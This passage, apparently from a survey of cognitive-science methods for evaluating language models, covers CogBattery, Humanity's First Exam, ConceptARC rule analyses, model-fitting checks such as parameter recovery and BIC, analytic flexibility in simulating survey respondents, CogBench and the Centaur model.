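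### Shared effects with different errors

Psychology experiments allow a finer comparison because they show what kinds of errors occur and under which conditions. *CogBattery* compares 54 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with people on text versions of 13 classic tasks. The models come from 23 families and range from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. The human data come from the studies each task is based on.

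In the 2-back task, people say "match" more often to lures (letters that appeared recently but in the wrong position) than to other non-matching letters. The models do too, so an evaluator who tested only for this effect would conclude that they behave like people. But the models said "match" to ordinary non-matching letters 32.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% for people.

The Stroop task gives a similar result. In the original, people name the colour of a word's ink, and make more errors when the word names a different colour. In the text version, a label replaces the ink. Conflict between the word and the colour increased errors by 5.1 percentage points in people and 37.1 in models. On conflict trials, the models gave the written word instead of the colour 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people.

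| Task and measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 2-back: says "match" to an ordinary non-matching letter | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| Stroop: rise in errors when word and colour conflict | 5.1 points | 37.1 points |
| Word lists: "recognises" a related word that was not on the list | 76.5% | 45.1% |
| False-belief stories: answers correctly | 98.3% | 77.2% |

Models do not make every human error more often than people do. After studying a list such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", people often wrongly claim to have seen "sleep", and the models did so less often. However, among the 21 models that could do this task at a basic level, a related measure showed no reliable difference from people.

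A similar check makes the 2-back result harder to interpret. Only 32 of the 54 models could tell matches from ordinary non-matches better than chance, and 19 of those scored below 60% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Many of the false alarms may therefore come from models that could hardly do the task, rather than from models that did it differently from people. The three models that reached 80% were the only ones in the study that reasoned before answering, and the only ones that separated matches from lures better than people did.

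Because the other 51 models answered immediately, the averages are weak evidence about today's leading systems, which normally reason first. The study included no closed models. No one gave the text versions to people, so each gap combines differences between people and machines with differences between the two tests, as with the visible letters in the 2-back task. The researchers also chose the key measure for each task after seeing initial results, which can make differences look larger than they would in a new study.

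### Size and the grouping of tasks

Larger models generally scored higher in *CogBattery* but were not consistently closer to people. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, Stroop errors rose only about 4 points more than in people, a difference that could be due to chance. Their rate of false alarms in the 2-back task, however, exceeded the human rate by 35 points, with a wide interval of 10 to 64. But in CogGym, larger models clearly matched people's average judgements better. The two results are compatible because predicting how people judge a story is a different problem from making the same mistakes as people in a memory task.

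The team also tested whether psychologists' categories describe the models' abilities. They grouped the 13 tasks by the area of psychology each came from: working memory, cognitive control, memory for events, social reasoning, and judging one's own accuracy. If these groups suit language models, a model's scores on two working-memory tasks should help predict its score on a third, beyond what its general performance predicts.

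The researchers made such predictions for each family of models after fitting their method to the other families. Information about the groups reduced the prediction error by 3%, but the interval ranged from about a 6% increase to a 6% reduction. They then tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes. About 15% of these groupings did at least as well as the psychological one.

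The test was probably sensitive enough to find a useful grouping. In simulated data with groups about as distinct as those in one human sample, the correct grouping ranked in the top 5% in 97 of 100 attempts. But when the team directly compared the strength of the groupings in that sample and in the models, they found no reliable difference. The result is a good reason not to average three scores and call that a model's "working memory". It doesn't prove that models have no such ability, because other tasks might measure it better.

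### Altered items

Another of *CogBattery*'s tasks shows how easily one version of a test can mislead. The models learned to classify strings of letters and bet one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always placed the same bet. Gemma 3 27B always bet one sweet although it classified 86.7% of the strings correctly, which looks like a lack of confidence.

The researchers then gave 51 of the models a version in which the letters A and B stood for the two bets, and swapped the letters halfway through the comparison. Thirty models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for. Only seven usually changed letters to keep the same bet. Most of the constant betting therefore seems to reflect a preference for a label, and is weak evidence about confidence.

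Swapping the labels is a simple robustness test. The evaluator changes something that should make no difference to a solver with the ability being tested, and checks whether performance drops. Such tests overlap with control conditions, but they can also reveal fragility when the evaluator has no particular shortcut in mind.

Lewis and Mitchell's scrambled alphabets, which were much harder for early GPT models than for people, are a well-known example. In one of the original puzzles, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to say what pqrs changes to. The usual answer is pqrt, because the last letter moves forward by one. If the evaluator prints an alphabet with t and k swapped, the letter after s is k, so the answer becomes pqrk. A solver that understands "the next letter" can adapt, while one that relies on the familiar alphabet will still say pqrt.

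Mitchell's essay, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, adds that some versions replaced the letters with symbols such as % and &, and that altered number puzzles and story analogies mostly gave similar results. The models are now old, and having to count positions complicates the comparison. The example is useful mainly for its method, since people had not outperformed the models on most of the original tests.

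Evaluators can use a model's errors to decide what to alter next. Mitchell describes research in which GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was an unusual piece of text, even though the task was otherwise equivalent. An evaluator could test a newer model for this by asking it to reverse two lists of words, one that becomes an ordinary sentence and one that becomes a jumble. A person copying the words in reverse order would probably find the two about equally easy.

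### Getting easy questions right every time

Newer models do very well on most simple questions, so some evaluators now test whether they do so reliably. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 text and image questions that most people should find easy. One shows a row of coffee mugs, and the model has to say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

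*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test whose questions come in families of four, each with one original and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models several times on each question. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and they could solve every family when given several tries. When they had to be right consistently across tries and variations, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

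A stricter rule lowers any score, so the drop alone doesn't show that the variations caused errors. A model that answers 97% of questions correctly, with random errors, will get four in a row right about 89% of the time and sixteen in a row about 61%. An evaluator can measure the effect of the variations by comparing four tries at one question with one try at each of four versions. A model that passes the repeated question more often is sensitive to the changes, while if it does equally well on both, its errors are probably more random.

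A user who gets a random error can ask again and compare the answers, but asking again is little help when a model always misreads a particular layout.

The scores also don't estimate how often models fail on simple questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. This makes the test good at finding weaknesses. The largest was visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with vision than with text.

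Humanity's First Exam measures reliability against an answer key. Showing that the models are less consistent than people would require people's scores on the same questions under the same rule, since people also sometimes miscount objects. Error consistency would be hard to measure here because a model that is 97% accurate misses only about 16 of the 544 questions on a single try.

Evaluators can apply the same idea to older tests. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) does this for six established benchmarks, including GSM8K, using a median of seven to ten wordings per question.

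### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

A correct answer can come from a rule that works only by luck. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set in which every puzzle is about one of 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

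In late 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on a set of ARC puzzles at its highest setting, and many people took this as a breakthrough in abstract reasoning. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined whether such models used the concepts the puzzles were meant to test. They gave 480 ConceptARC items to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model for both the rule and the finished grid. The human answers came from an earlier study.

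On accuracy alone, o3 looked human-level. It solved 75.6% of the items when it received the grids as numbers and could run code, and people solved 73%. The researchers then sorted the stated rules into those that expressed the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit the examples. Four people independently classified a sample of the rules and gave the same label 84.8% of the time on average.

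One puzzle requires the solver to remove the top and bottom objects, and a human participant wrote almost exactly that. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, where overlapping shapes form a stack, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle. That rule gave the right answer, but it would fail if another shape filled a smaller share of its rectangle than the bottom one did.

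Among correct answers, the stated rule was the intended one 72.7% of the time for o3, 72.4% for Gemini and 80.3% for Claude, compared with 91.1% for people. Models' rules referred to cells, rows and numbers more often than people's did, and to objects and shapes less often.

The 91% figure for people is uncertain because it leaves out the 19% of their rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If none of the people who gave those responses had the intended idea, the figure would be 74%, about the same as for the models. If all of them did, it would be 93%. Relying on the 91% means assuming that they understood the puzzles as well as the people who wrote clear rules. The earlier study also collected no rules for wrong answers, so nobody can compare how people and models fail.

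People saw coloured pictures, while the models received digits. People looking at colours have no reason to notice that red is 2 and green is 3, but they might use such patterns if given the digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether they would. They reply that others had used scores on the same digits as evidence of human-like abstraction, and that the rules undermine this inference whatever people would do with digits.

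When the models received pictures instead, accuracy understated how often they found the intended rule. With code available, o3 solved 29.2% of the items but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini solved 5.8% and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or the position of an object, so they could fail to produce the right grid even when they had understood the puzzle.

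### Whether the stated rule is the one used

A model could find an answer in one way and then write down a plausible but unrelated rule, as people can. Beger and colleagues therefore checked whether each rule described the grid that came with it. For every model, more than 90% of the rules did, with both digits and pictures.

This check is weak when the answer is correct, because many rules produce the same correct grid. Wrong answers provide better evidence. If a model states an odd rule and makes exactly the mistake that the rule implies, it probably used that rule or something close to it. Even then, the model may have chosen the grid first and written a rule to fit it.

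A stronger test uses the stated rule to predict answers to new items. Suppose a model's stated rule is to remove the two smallest objects, when the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom ones. The evaluator draws new grids in which the top and bottom objects are the largest. If the model now removes the small objects in the middle, its statement was informative. If it removes the top and bottom ones, it was not using the stated rule. Shuffling the digits that stand for the colours would test any rule that depends on their order. Beger and colleagues report preliminary experiments suggesting that models had become too dependent on the usual digits in ARC and its successor.

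The evaluator should repeat these tests because a model may use different rules from run to run. Beger and colleagues ran 48 items three times without code. The models' overall rates were stable, but the rule a model stated for an item fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. An evaluator therefore needs stated rules from several runs before describing how a model usually solves a puzzle.

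Giving a model many grids for the same puzzle also tests whether it has a general rule. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The most accurate of the open-weight models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. The researchers reviewed every puzzle by hand to make sure the examples determined the rule. They tested only models, so the result cannot show whether people would be more consistent.

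A model that solves four grids out of ten may have a rule that works only in some cases, or it may have the right rule but make mistakes in drawing the grid. The pattern of its errors can help show which. Drawing mistakes should be scattered, while a partial rule should fail whenever a particular feature is present, such as two objects of the same size.

Mondorf and colleagues also looked for signs of abstraction in the models' internal activity. They recorded Qwen3.5-27B's activity after it had read each puzzle's examples, and measured how often two puzzles of the same type produced more similar activity than two of different types, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. At the layer where the pattern was clearest, the figure was 73.4% for puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and 64.5% for puzzles that shared a ConceptARC concept. Visual similarity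 between the puzzles explained little of the result for operations.

The model therefore seems to represent the action to perform on the objects more distinctly than the concept the puzzle was designed to test. This is only a correlation, and Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that the model uses these representations to find its answers. They suggest altering the model's internal activity directly, for example by shifting it from the pattern for recolouring towards the pattern for moving. If the model then moved objects that it would otherwise have recoloured, that would be much better evidence of how it solves the puzzles than a rule it writes down.

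## Fitting models to choices and checking the fit

The order of a system's choices is evidence about how it reaches its answers, as are its stated rules and internal activity. Modellers write down a procedure that might have produced the choices, find the version that matches them best, and then test whether the match is good evidence for the procedure. AI evaluators need the same tests when they fit a cognitive model to a language model's choices, and when they adjust prompts and settings until a language model's answers look human, which is also a kind of fitting.

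### The likelihood of a sequence of choices

The slot-machine model gives a probability for every choice a player could make. To see how well it fits a real player, the modeller feeds it that player's history one play at a time and records the probability it gave to each choice the player actually made.

Suppose a player chooses machine A and wins, chooses A again and gets nothing, switches to B and wins, and then chooses B again. The table compares a slow learner (α = 0.2) with a fast one (α = 0.8). Both initially value each machine at 0.5 and have an inverse temperature of 5.

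| Play | Choice | Probability from slow learner | Probability from fast learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (wins) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | A (gets nothing) | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 3 | B (wins) | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| 4 | B | 0.65 | 0.97 |

Multiplying the probabilities in a column gives the likelihood of the whole sequence, which is 0.11 for the slow learner and 0.36 for the fast one. A model that guesses would give 0.5⁴, or 0.06. Over hundreds of plays the product becomes so small that a computer may round it to zero, so modellers add up logarithms instead. Dividing by the number of choices, n, makes sequences of different lengths comparable:

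negative log-likelihood = −(1/n) × sum of log(probability of each choice made)

This measures error, so lower is better. It is 0.56 for the slow learner, 0.26 for the fast learner and 0.693 for guessing. Confident mistakes raise it the most. Each choice the player makes adds 0.693 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01.

### Searching for the best values

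Fitting means finding the parameter values that give the lowest negative log-likelihood. With two parameters, the modeller can try every combination on a fine grid. Each further parameter multiplies the number of combinations, so for larger models the modeller uses an optimiser, a program that starts from one set of values and keeps moving to better ones nearby.

An optimiser can get stuck at a set of parameter values that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wilson and Collins show this with a model that combines value learning and working memory. They recommend starting from many random points, keeping the best result, and adding starting points until the result stops improving. They also warn that a best value at the edge of the permitted range often indicates a problem.

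### Held-out data and penalties for complexity

Extra parameters almost always improve the fit to the data used to set them. Wilson and Collins give the extreme example of a model with one parameter per choice. Each parameter records what the player chose, so the model fits perfectly but explains nothing. Pitt and Myung point out in *When a good fit can be bad* that human data are noisy, and a flexible model can fit the noise along with the behaviour.

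The most direct protection against overfitting is to fit the model on some of the data and score it on the rest. In a learning task, each choice depends on earlier ones, so holding out whole games or players gives a cleaner test than holding out scattered choices.

When there are too few data for this, modellers add a penalty for each free parameter. A common version is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where k is the number of free parameters, n the number of choices, and the log-likelihood is the sum over all choices:

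BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + k × log(n)

Suppose a one-parameter model of 100 choices has a log-likelihood of −60 and a two-parameter model has −58. Their BICs are 124.6 and 125.2, so BIC slightly favours the simpler model. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty of only 2 per parameter, giving 122 and 120, so it favours the more complex model.

Lee, Criss and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Modeling in Cognitive Science*, give a similar example with two invented models of ten conditions. Correlation and log-likelihood favour one model, while root-mean-squared error, AIC and BIC favour the other. All five measures are in common use, so a researcher who chose one after seeing the results could defend either conclusion.

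### Parameter recovery

Fitting software returns a learning rate whether or not the data contain enough information to estimate one. Parameter recovery checks whether the estimates can be trusted. The modeller simulates players with known learning rates and inverse temperatures, fits the model to their choices, and compares the estimates with the true values. If the estimates hardly correlate with the true values, the code has a bug or the task is too short or badly designed for estimating these parameters.

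As in the earlier example, a slow learner who almost always chooses the option it values most can at first behave just like a fast learner who chooses less consistently. With too little data, errors in the fitted learning rate and inverse temperature therefore offset each other, and the modeller may find a correlation between the two parameters that the fitting created. Very high inverse temperatures are also hard to recover, because they all produce nearly the same choices.

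A model can also give poor parameter estimates if it leaves out something that affects choices, even if that influence is irrelevant to the research question. Wilson and Collins simulated players who learned from rewards but were also biased towards the left-hand machine. Fitting a model without this side bias gave poor estimates of both the learning rate and the inverse temperature. Adding a parameter for the bias greatly improved both. Language models often prefer the option they read first, so it is worth including a parameter for that bias when fitting their choices.

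Successful recovery is a best case, because the artificial players really do follow the model and real ones probably don't.

### Model recovery

Model recovery applies the same idea to the choice between models. The modeller simulates players from each model, fits every model to every player, and counts how often the comparison picks the true one. The result is a confusion matrix. The figures in this one are invented:

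| Players simulated from | Random best | Value learner best | Value learner with habit best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Value learner | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| Value learner with a habit of repeating | 30% | 35% | 35% |

The bottom row shows that the comparison identifies the habitual learner only about a third of the time. If the three kinds of player are equally common, the columns show how often the winning model is the correct one. The habit model is correct in 35 of the 41 cases it wins (85%), while random choice is correct in only 98 of 148 (66%). In this set-up, it would be good evidence of habit if the habit model won, but only weak evidence against habit if it lost.

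Wilson and Collins found a stronger version of this pattern with five models and noisy simulated players. The random-choice model always fitted random players best, but the most complex model fitted players simulated from it best only 30% of the time. Yet a player whom the complex model fitted best had a 97% chance of having come from it, compared with 54% for the random-choice model. The models were much easier to tell apart when the players were less noisy, so simulated players should resemble the real ones.

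### How persuasive is a good fit?

Roberts and Pashler argued in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000) that psychologists were wrong to treat a close fit as support for a theory with free parameters. A reader also needs to know which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those outcomes out, and whether other outcomes were likely.

Suppose an experiment finds that 45% of people return to a slot machine after it pays nothing. Theory 1 can produce any figure from 0 to 100% if the modeller adjusts its parameters, while Theory 2 can produce only 40 to 50%. Both theories fit the result, but only Theory 2 could have failed to fit it. Even so, Theory 2's success means little if the margin of error runs from 20 to 70%, since the true figure might be one that Theory 2 can't produce. It also means little if every earlier experiment and every rival theory had already given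 a figure between 40 and 50%.

Roberts and Pashler went further and said that no theory supported mainly by good fits seemed to have led to demonstrable progress. Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe replied in 2002 that theory development should begin with good fits, though not end with them. This is a fair correction, because a theory that cannot fit the data at all has a bigger problem than one that fits too easily, but it does not refute Roberts and Pashler's main argument.

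Measuring what a theory could have fitted is difficult, because counting its free parameters is not enough. Preacher (2006) fitted two statistical models, each with five free parameters, to random data. The average error was 0.246 for one and 0.082 for the other, so the second was much better at fitting noise. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues attribute this tendency, called fitting propensity, to the form of a model's equations as well as the number of its parameters. AIC and BIC, which count parameters, would have given Preacher's two models the same penalty.

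In 2015 Veksler, Myers and Gluck proposed measuring a model's flexibility directly, as the proportion of all possible data patterns that it can produce. Evans, Howard and colleagues (2017) replied in *Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit* that this measure is unreliable, and can go wrong even when one model is a special case of another and it should be clear which is more flexible. They prefer established methods such as cross-validation, which repeats the held-out test on different parts of the data, and Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under each model when averaged over its plausible parameter values.

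Researchers also disagree about what a model should be good at. Danielle Navarro argued in 2019 that explaining why a qualitative pattern appears is often more useful than measuring fit precisely, because the measure may depend on minor assumptions. For example, a theory of choice may predict which gamble people prefer but need a separate assumption about how often they choose the other by mistake. Evans (2020) replied in *What factors are most important in finding the best model* that focusing on one pattern ignores the rest of the data, and that a theorist who can freely change "minor" assumptions can make a model fit anything. He agreed that visible patterns are the easiest way to find out what a model gets wrong.

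### Predicting the next choice and running alone

Stefano Palminteri, Valentin Wyart and Etienne Koechlin showed in 2017 that the best-fitting model can fail to reproduce the behaviour it is supposed to explain. They distinguished a model's predictive performance from its generative performance. Predictive performance is how well the model forecasts a person's next response given that person's earlier ones, and generative performance is how well it reproduces the behaviour when it runs on its own responses.

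Suppose machine A pays out on 80% of plays and machine B on 20%, and the rates swap after 50 plays. A person picks A for 55 plays, notices the change, and picks B for the remaining 45. They chose the better machine on 95 of the 100 plays.

Consider a model that ignores rewards and just repeats the last choice with some fixed probability. The person repeated their choice on 98 of 99 occasions, so the best-fitting probability is 98/99. The negative log-likelihood is then:

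−[(98/99) × log(98/99) + (1/99) × log(1/99)] = 0.056

This is a tiny fraction of the 0.693 for guessing. A noisy win-stay-lose-shift model makes many wrong predictions, because the person sensibly stayed through most of their losses. If the machines pay out about as often as expected, the model correctly predicts 77 of the 99 choices, and its negative log-likelihood is 0.53.

| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Plays on the better machine when run alone |
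|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0.693 | 50% |
| Repeats the last choice | 0.056 | 50% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.53 | 66% |

When the repeating model runs alone, it has no human choices to copy. In 37% of runs it never switches. Its chance of switching in the ten plays after the machines swap is about 10%, the same as in any other ten plays. It predicted the person's choices well only because their earlier choices already reflected what they had learned. The win-stay-lose-shift model predicts badly but responds to rewards, and it moves to the machine that is now better soon after the swap.

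Palminteri and colleagues' example, as Wilson and Collins describe it, has the same structure, with an artificial learner in place of the person. Wilson and Collins would discard the repeating model despite its better fit. They add that the rival model's poor fit suggests that it is missing something too, and that the next step might be a model combining both. Such a model would probably also predict best, which gives some support to Evans's view, because the quantitative comparison went wrong only because neither candidate was good enough.

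A fitted model can also score too high when run by itself. In another of Wilson and Collins's examples, a learner can't see which of three pictures is on the screen, so it settles on the button that is right for two of them. A model that can see the pictures predicts these steady choices very well, even better than it predicts those of a noisy learner that can see them. But when the modeller runs the fitted model by itself, it uses the pictures and scores higher than the learner it was fitted to.

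Negative log-likelihood also lacks an obvious ideal value. If a person chooses A 70% of the time entirely at random, even a perfect model scores 0.611. An evaluator who sees only that score might think the model could be much better. The best check is to simulate the fitted model and compare its behaviour with the person's, including its learning curve and its switching after losses. Critics of Centaur, a language model trained to predict human choices, later applied this kind of test to it.

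### Evaluation settings as free parameters

A researcher who compares a language model with people has to choose a model, a prompt, a temperature (which sets how random the model's answers are) and a scoring rule. If the researcher tries several combinations and keeps the one that looks most human, these choices act as free parameters, even though they aren't counted in any formula. In the inspection game, for example, changing the prompt was enough to raise GPT-4.1 to about the human average.

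Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured the problem for simulated survey respondents. The human data came from 85 people who had answered two questionnaires, one about whether the world is just and one about their gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. Cummins simulated these people in 252 ways, varying the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the personal details in the prompt, and the number of questions presented at once.

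The two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26 among the human participants, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The closest was 0.24, from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 1.5 changed it to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 changed it to 0.00. The set-ups that ranked the participants more accurately tended, if anything, to be slightly worse at reproducing the correlation.

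The human correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 85 people. To check how much this mattered, Cummins split them into random halves. One half's correlation typically differed from the other's by 0.24, and the simulated correlations differed from it by 0.26, so the average set-up was about as accurate as a small human sample. On average, only 45.4% of the 252 simulated set-ups came closer than the human half did, but at least one came closer in 99.7% of the splits. A researcher who is free to report only the best set-up can therefore nearly always claim to have outperformed real data.

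Cummins then re-examined a well-known 2023 study in which GPT-3 reproduced the relationships between Americans' political attitudes, votes and backgrounds. In the original study, GPT-3's pattern had a correlation of 0.72 with the human one. Cummins tried 66 alternative set-ups with 500 respondents, and the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across the 53 set-ups that gave usable results.

Testing on held-out data shows how much of a good match is luck. Cummins picked the best set-up using half of the people and tested it on the other half. In the first study, its error rose from 0.003 to 0.381, which is larger than the correlation it was supposed to estimate. In the second, the match fell only from 0.877 to 0.804. The second study's larger sample probably explains much of the difference, though Cummins mentions other possibilities.

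Testing on new people is a weaker check than testing on new experiments. GPT-3.5 at a high temperature with full personal details was the type of set-up that did best on the political data, but it ranked at only the 27th percentile for recovering the correlation between the two questionnaires. An evaluator with 40 experiments could use 20 to choose the prompt and settings, then run the chosen set-up once on the other 20 and report that result. An evaluator with no data to spare can fix the settings in advance or publish the results for every reasonable combination.

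Lee and colleagues recommend preregistration, which means publicly recording the models and the scoring rule before seeing the data. They allow researchers to depart from the plan when the data violate its assumptions, as long as they document the change. Researchers can also explore prompts freely at an early stage, but it is a mistake to present the best-performing prompt as if it were the only one tried.

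### CogBench

Researchers can also treat a language model as the participant and fit cognitive models to its choices. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) did this for 35 language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. It used seven experiments: three slot-machine tasks, a two-stage planning game, a probability puzzle, choices between money now and money later, and a game in which the player pumps up a balloon for rewards that vanish if it pops. The experiments give ten measures of behaviour, as well as performance scores. A value of 0 matches a random player and 1 matches the average person.

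Scores and behavioural measures often led to different conclusions. In one slot-machine task, the player sees four results and then gets either one free choice or six. Trying the less familiar machine is more useful with six choices left, so a player who explores deliberately should do it more often then. Six of seven well-known language models earned more than people but showed little human-like exploration. In the balloon game, two versions of LLaMA-2 had the same score but opposite attitudes to risk. None of the seven models resembled people on most of the behavioural measures.

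Two of the ten measures come from fitting the Rescorla–Wagner model to a language model's choices. The language model visits four imaginary casinos 24 times each and chooses between two machines in each casino. Coda-Forno and colleagues report the learning rate with the lowest negative log-likelihood. They then fit a version with separate learning rates for results that are better and worse than expected, and report the difference as "optimism bias". A player with rates of 0.4 and 0.1, respectively, would score 0.3, meaning that their estimates change more after better-than-expected results. Six of the seven well-known models had a very strong optimism bias.

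*Centaur* reported that its model behaved more like people than the parent model did on all ten of CogBench's behavioural measures, and *NeuReasoner* (2026), a study of how to draw out reasoning in language models, uses CogBench as its main evaluation. Both CogBench and *NeuReasoner* set the temperature to 0, so that a model always gives its most probable answer. A model that gives machine A a probability of 51% then makes the same choice as one that gives it 99%. An estimate of how consistently a language model follows its preferences therefore applies to temperature 0, and may not hold at the temperature its users get.

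### When the fitted model is wrong

An estimate of optimism bias assumes that the player learns by something like the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and it can be wrong if they don't. In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, Sugawara and Katahira (2021) simulated players who learned equally from good and bad results but also tended to repeat their earlier choices. Fitting the model with two learning rates to these players' choices produced a false optimism bias. The model has no term for habit, so when a player sticks with a machine after a loss, it can account for this only through a low learning rate for losses.

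The reverse error also occurs. A model with habit but only one learning rate detected habits in simulated players who were optimistic but had no habits. A hybrid model with habit and two learning rates distinguished optimism from habit. In data from 143 real people who saw only the results of their own choices, the two-rate model detected an optimism bias, but the hybrid model did not. In two older datasets where other researchers had reported such a bias, it remained in one and disappeared in the other.

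Learning rates that change over time, like habit, may make learning look biased. *Learning From Success or Failure?*, a study of a card-gambling task, found a bias towards learning from good results that remained after allowing for habit but vanished when learning rates could change over time. The simpler model fitted 55 participants better and the more complex one 54. The fit therefore gave no reason to prefer either model, though only one showed the bias.

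CogBench used the kind of two-rate model that produced the false biases, so its optimism scores may partly or wholly reflect a tendency to repeat choices. This is plausible because language models can be extremely repetitive. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* gave three of them a choice between two machines that each paid out 25% of the time. At the least random setting, DeepSeek chose the same machine on at least 80% of plays in 97% of runs. It switched after only 3% of losses.

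The researchers fitted the Rescorla–Wagner model and concluded that the language models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically. But the estimated inverse temperatures were about 4.998, just below the maximum of 5 that the researchers had allowed. They consider the result genuine but recommend that future work check it by adding repetition to the model.

A rough calculation shows that the fitted model probably could not reproduce DeepSeek's behaviour if it ran alone. The model starts by valuing both machines at 0, so it would choose at random until the first win. A player who then stayed on one machine would come to value it at about 0.25. With an inverse temperature of 5, the probability of staying is 1 / [1 + exp(−5 × 0.25)], or 0.78. The model would therefore leave about one time in five, far more often than DeepSeek did. This makes its learning rate doubtful as a description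 of how DeepSeek learns.

An estimate from a wrong model can still be useful as a summary. If a new version of a system has a much higher "learning rate" on the same task with the same settings, its choices have changed in some way that the developer may want to investigate. But nobody should expect the number to carry over to another task, or assume that a person and a machine with the same number learn in the same way.

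An evaluator can test whether a language model is optimistic or just repetitive by giving it an invented history of choices. Suppose the prompt lists ten plays on each of two machines. Machine A paid $1 half the time and nothing the other half, and machine B always paid 50 cents. A repetitive player would have no reason to prefer either machine, as long as the evaluator varies which one comes last. An optimistic player, with a learning rate of 0.4 for better-than-expected payouts and 0.2 for worse ones, would come to value A at around 67 cents and should choose it. A taste for risk would lead to the same choice, so the evaluator would also need to ask the model what it expects each machine to pay.

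## Centaur and other models trained on human choices

The cognitive scientist Marcel Binz and his colleagues trained Centaur, a language model, on the choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. Their paper, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), says that Centaur can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They call it a step towards a unified theory of the mind and leave the theory itself to future research. Critics have since tested whether Centaur uses the instructions it is given, whether it behaves like a person when it generates choices on its own, and whether it explains anything. Its predictions have held up fairly well, at least for experiments similar to those in its training data, but the case for using it in place of participants is much weaker.

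### Training data and method

The training data, called Psych-101, contain 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, mostly in experiments on learning and decision-making. Psych-101 records each person's session as one transcript, with the instructions, what the person saw, the keys they pressed and the results.

The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They kept these parameters fixed and trained only newly added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. The training score depended only on the probability the model gave to people's responses, so the model learned to predict those responses rather than the wording of the instructions. One pass through the data took about five days on a single processor. Longer training made the model overfit.

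### Predicting new participants and altered tasks

In each experiment, the team trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. At each point in a session, Centaur received the transcript so far, including the person's real choices, and assigned a probability to what the person did next. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 | Specialised cognitive models |
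|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Game with three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave about 64% probability to what the person did, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama.

Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments for which its developers had such a model. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, gives the figure as 159 of 160 experiments, which is too high because the developers' 14 specialised models did not cover every experiment. Oh and Gobet merge experiments that share a task and count 46 tasks, 38 of which have a published comparison.

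Each altered task differed more from the training data than the one before. In the two-step task, a player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet but sometimes to the other one. The player then picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. This story was in Centaur's training data, and the test replaced it with one about magic carpets. The slot-machine test used three machines, whereas the training data had games with two machines or more than three. The logic questions came from a law school admission test, and the team had deliberately kept logical reasoning out of the training data.

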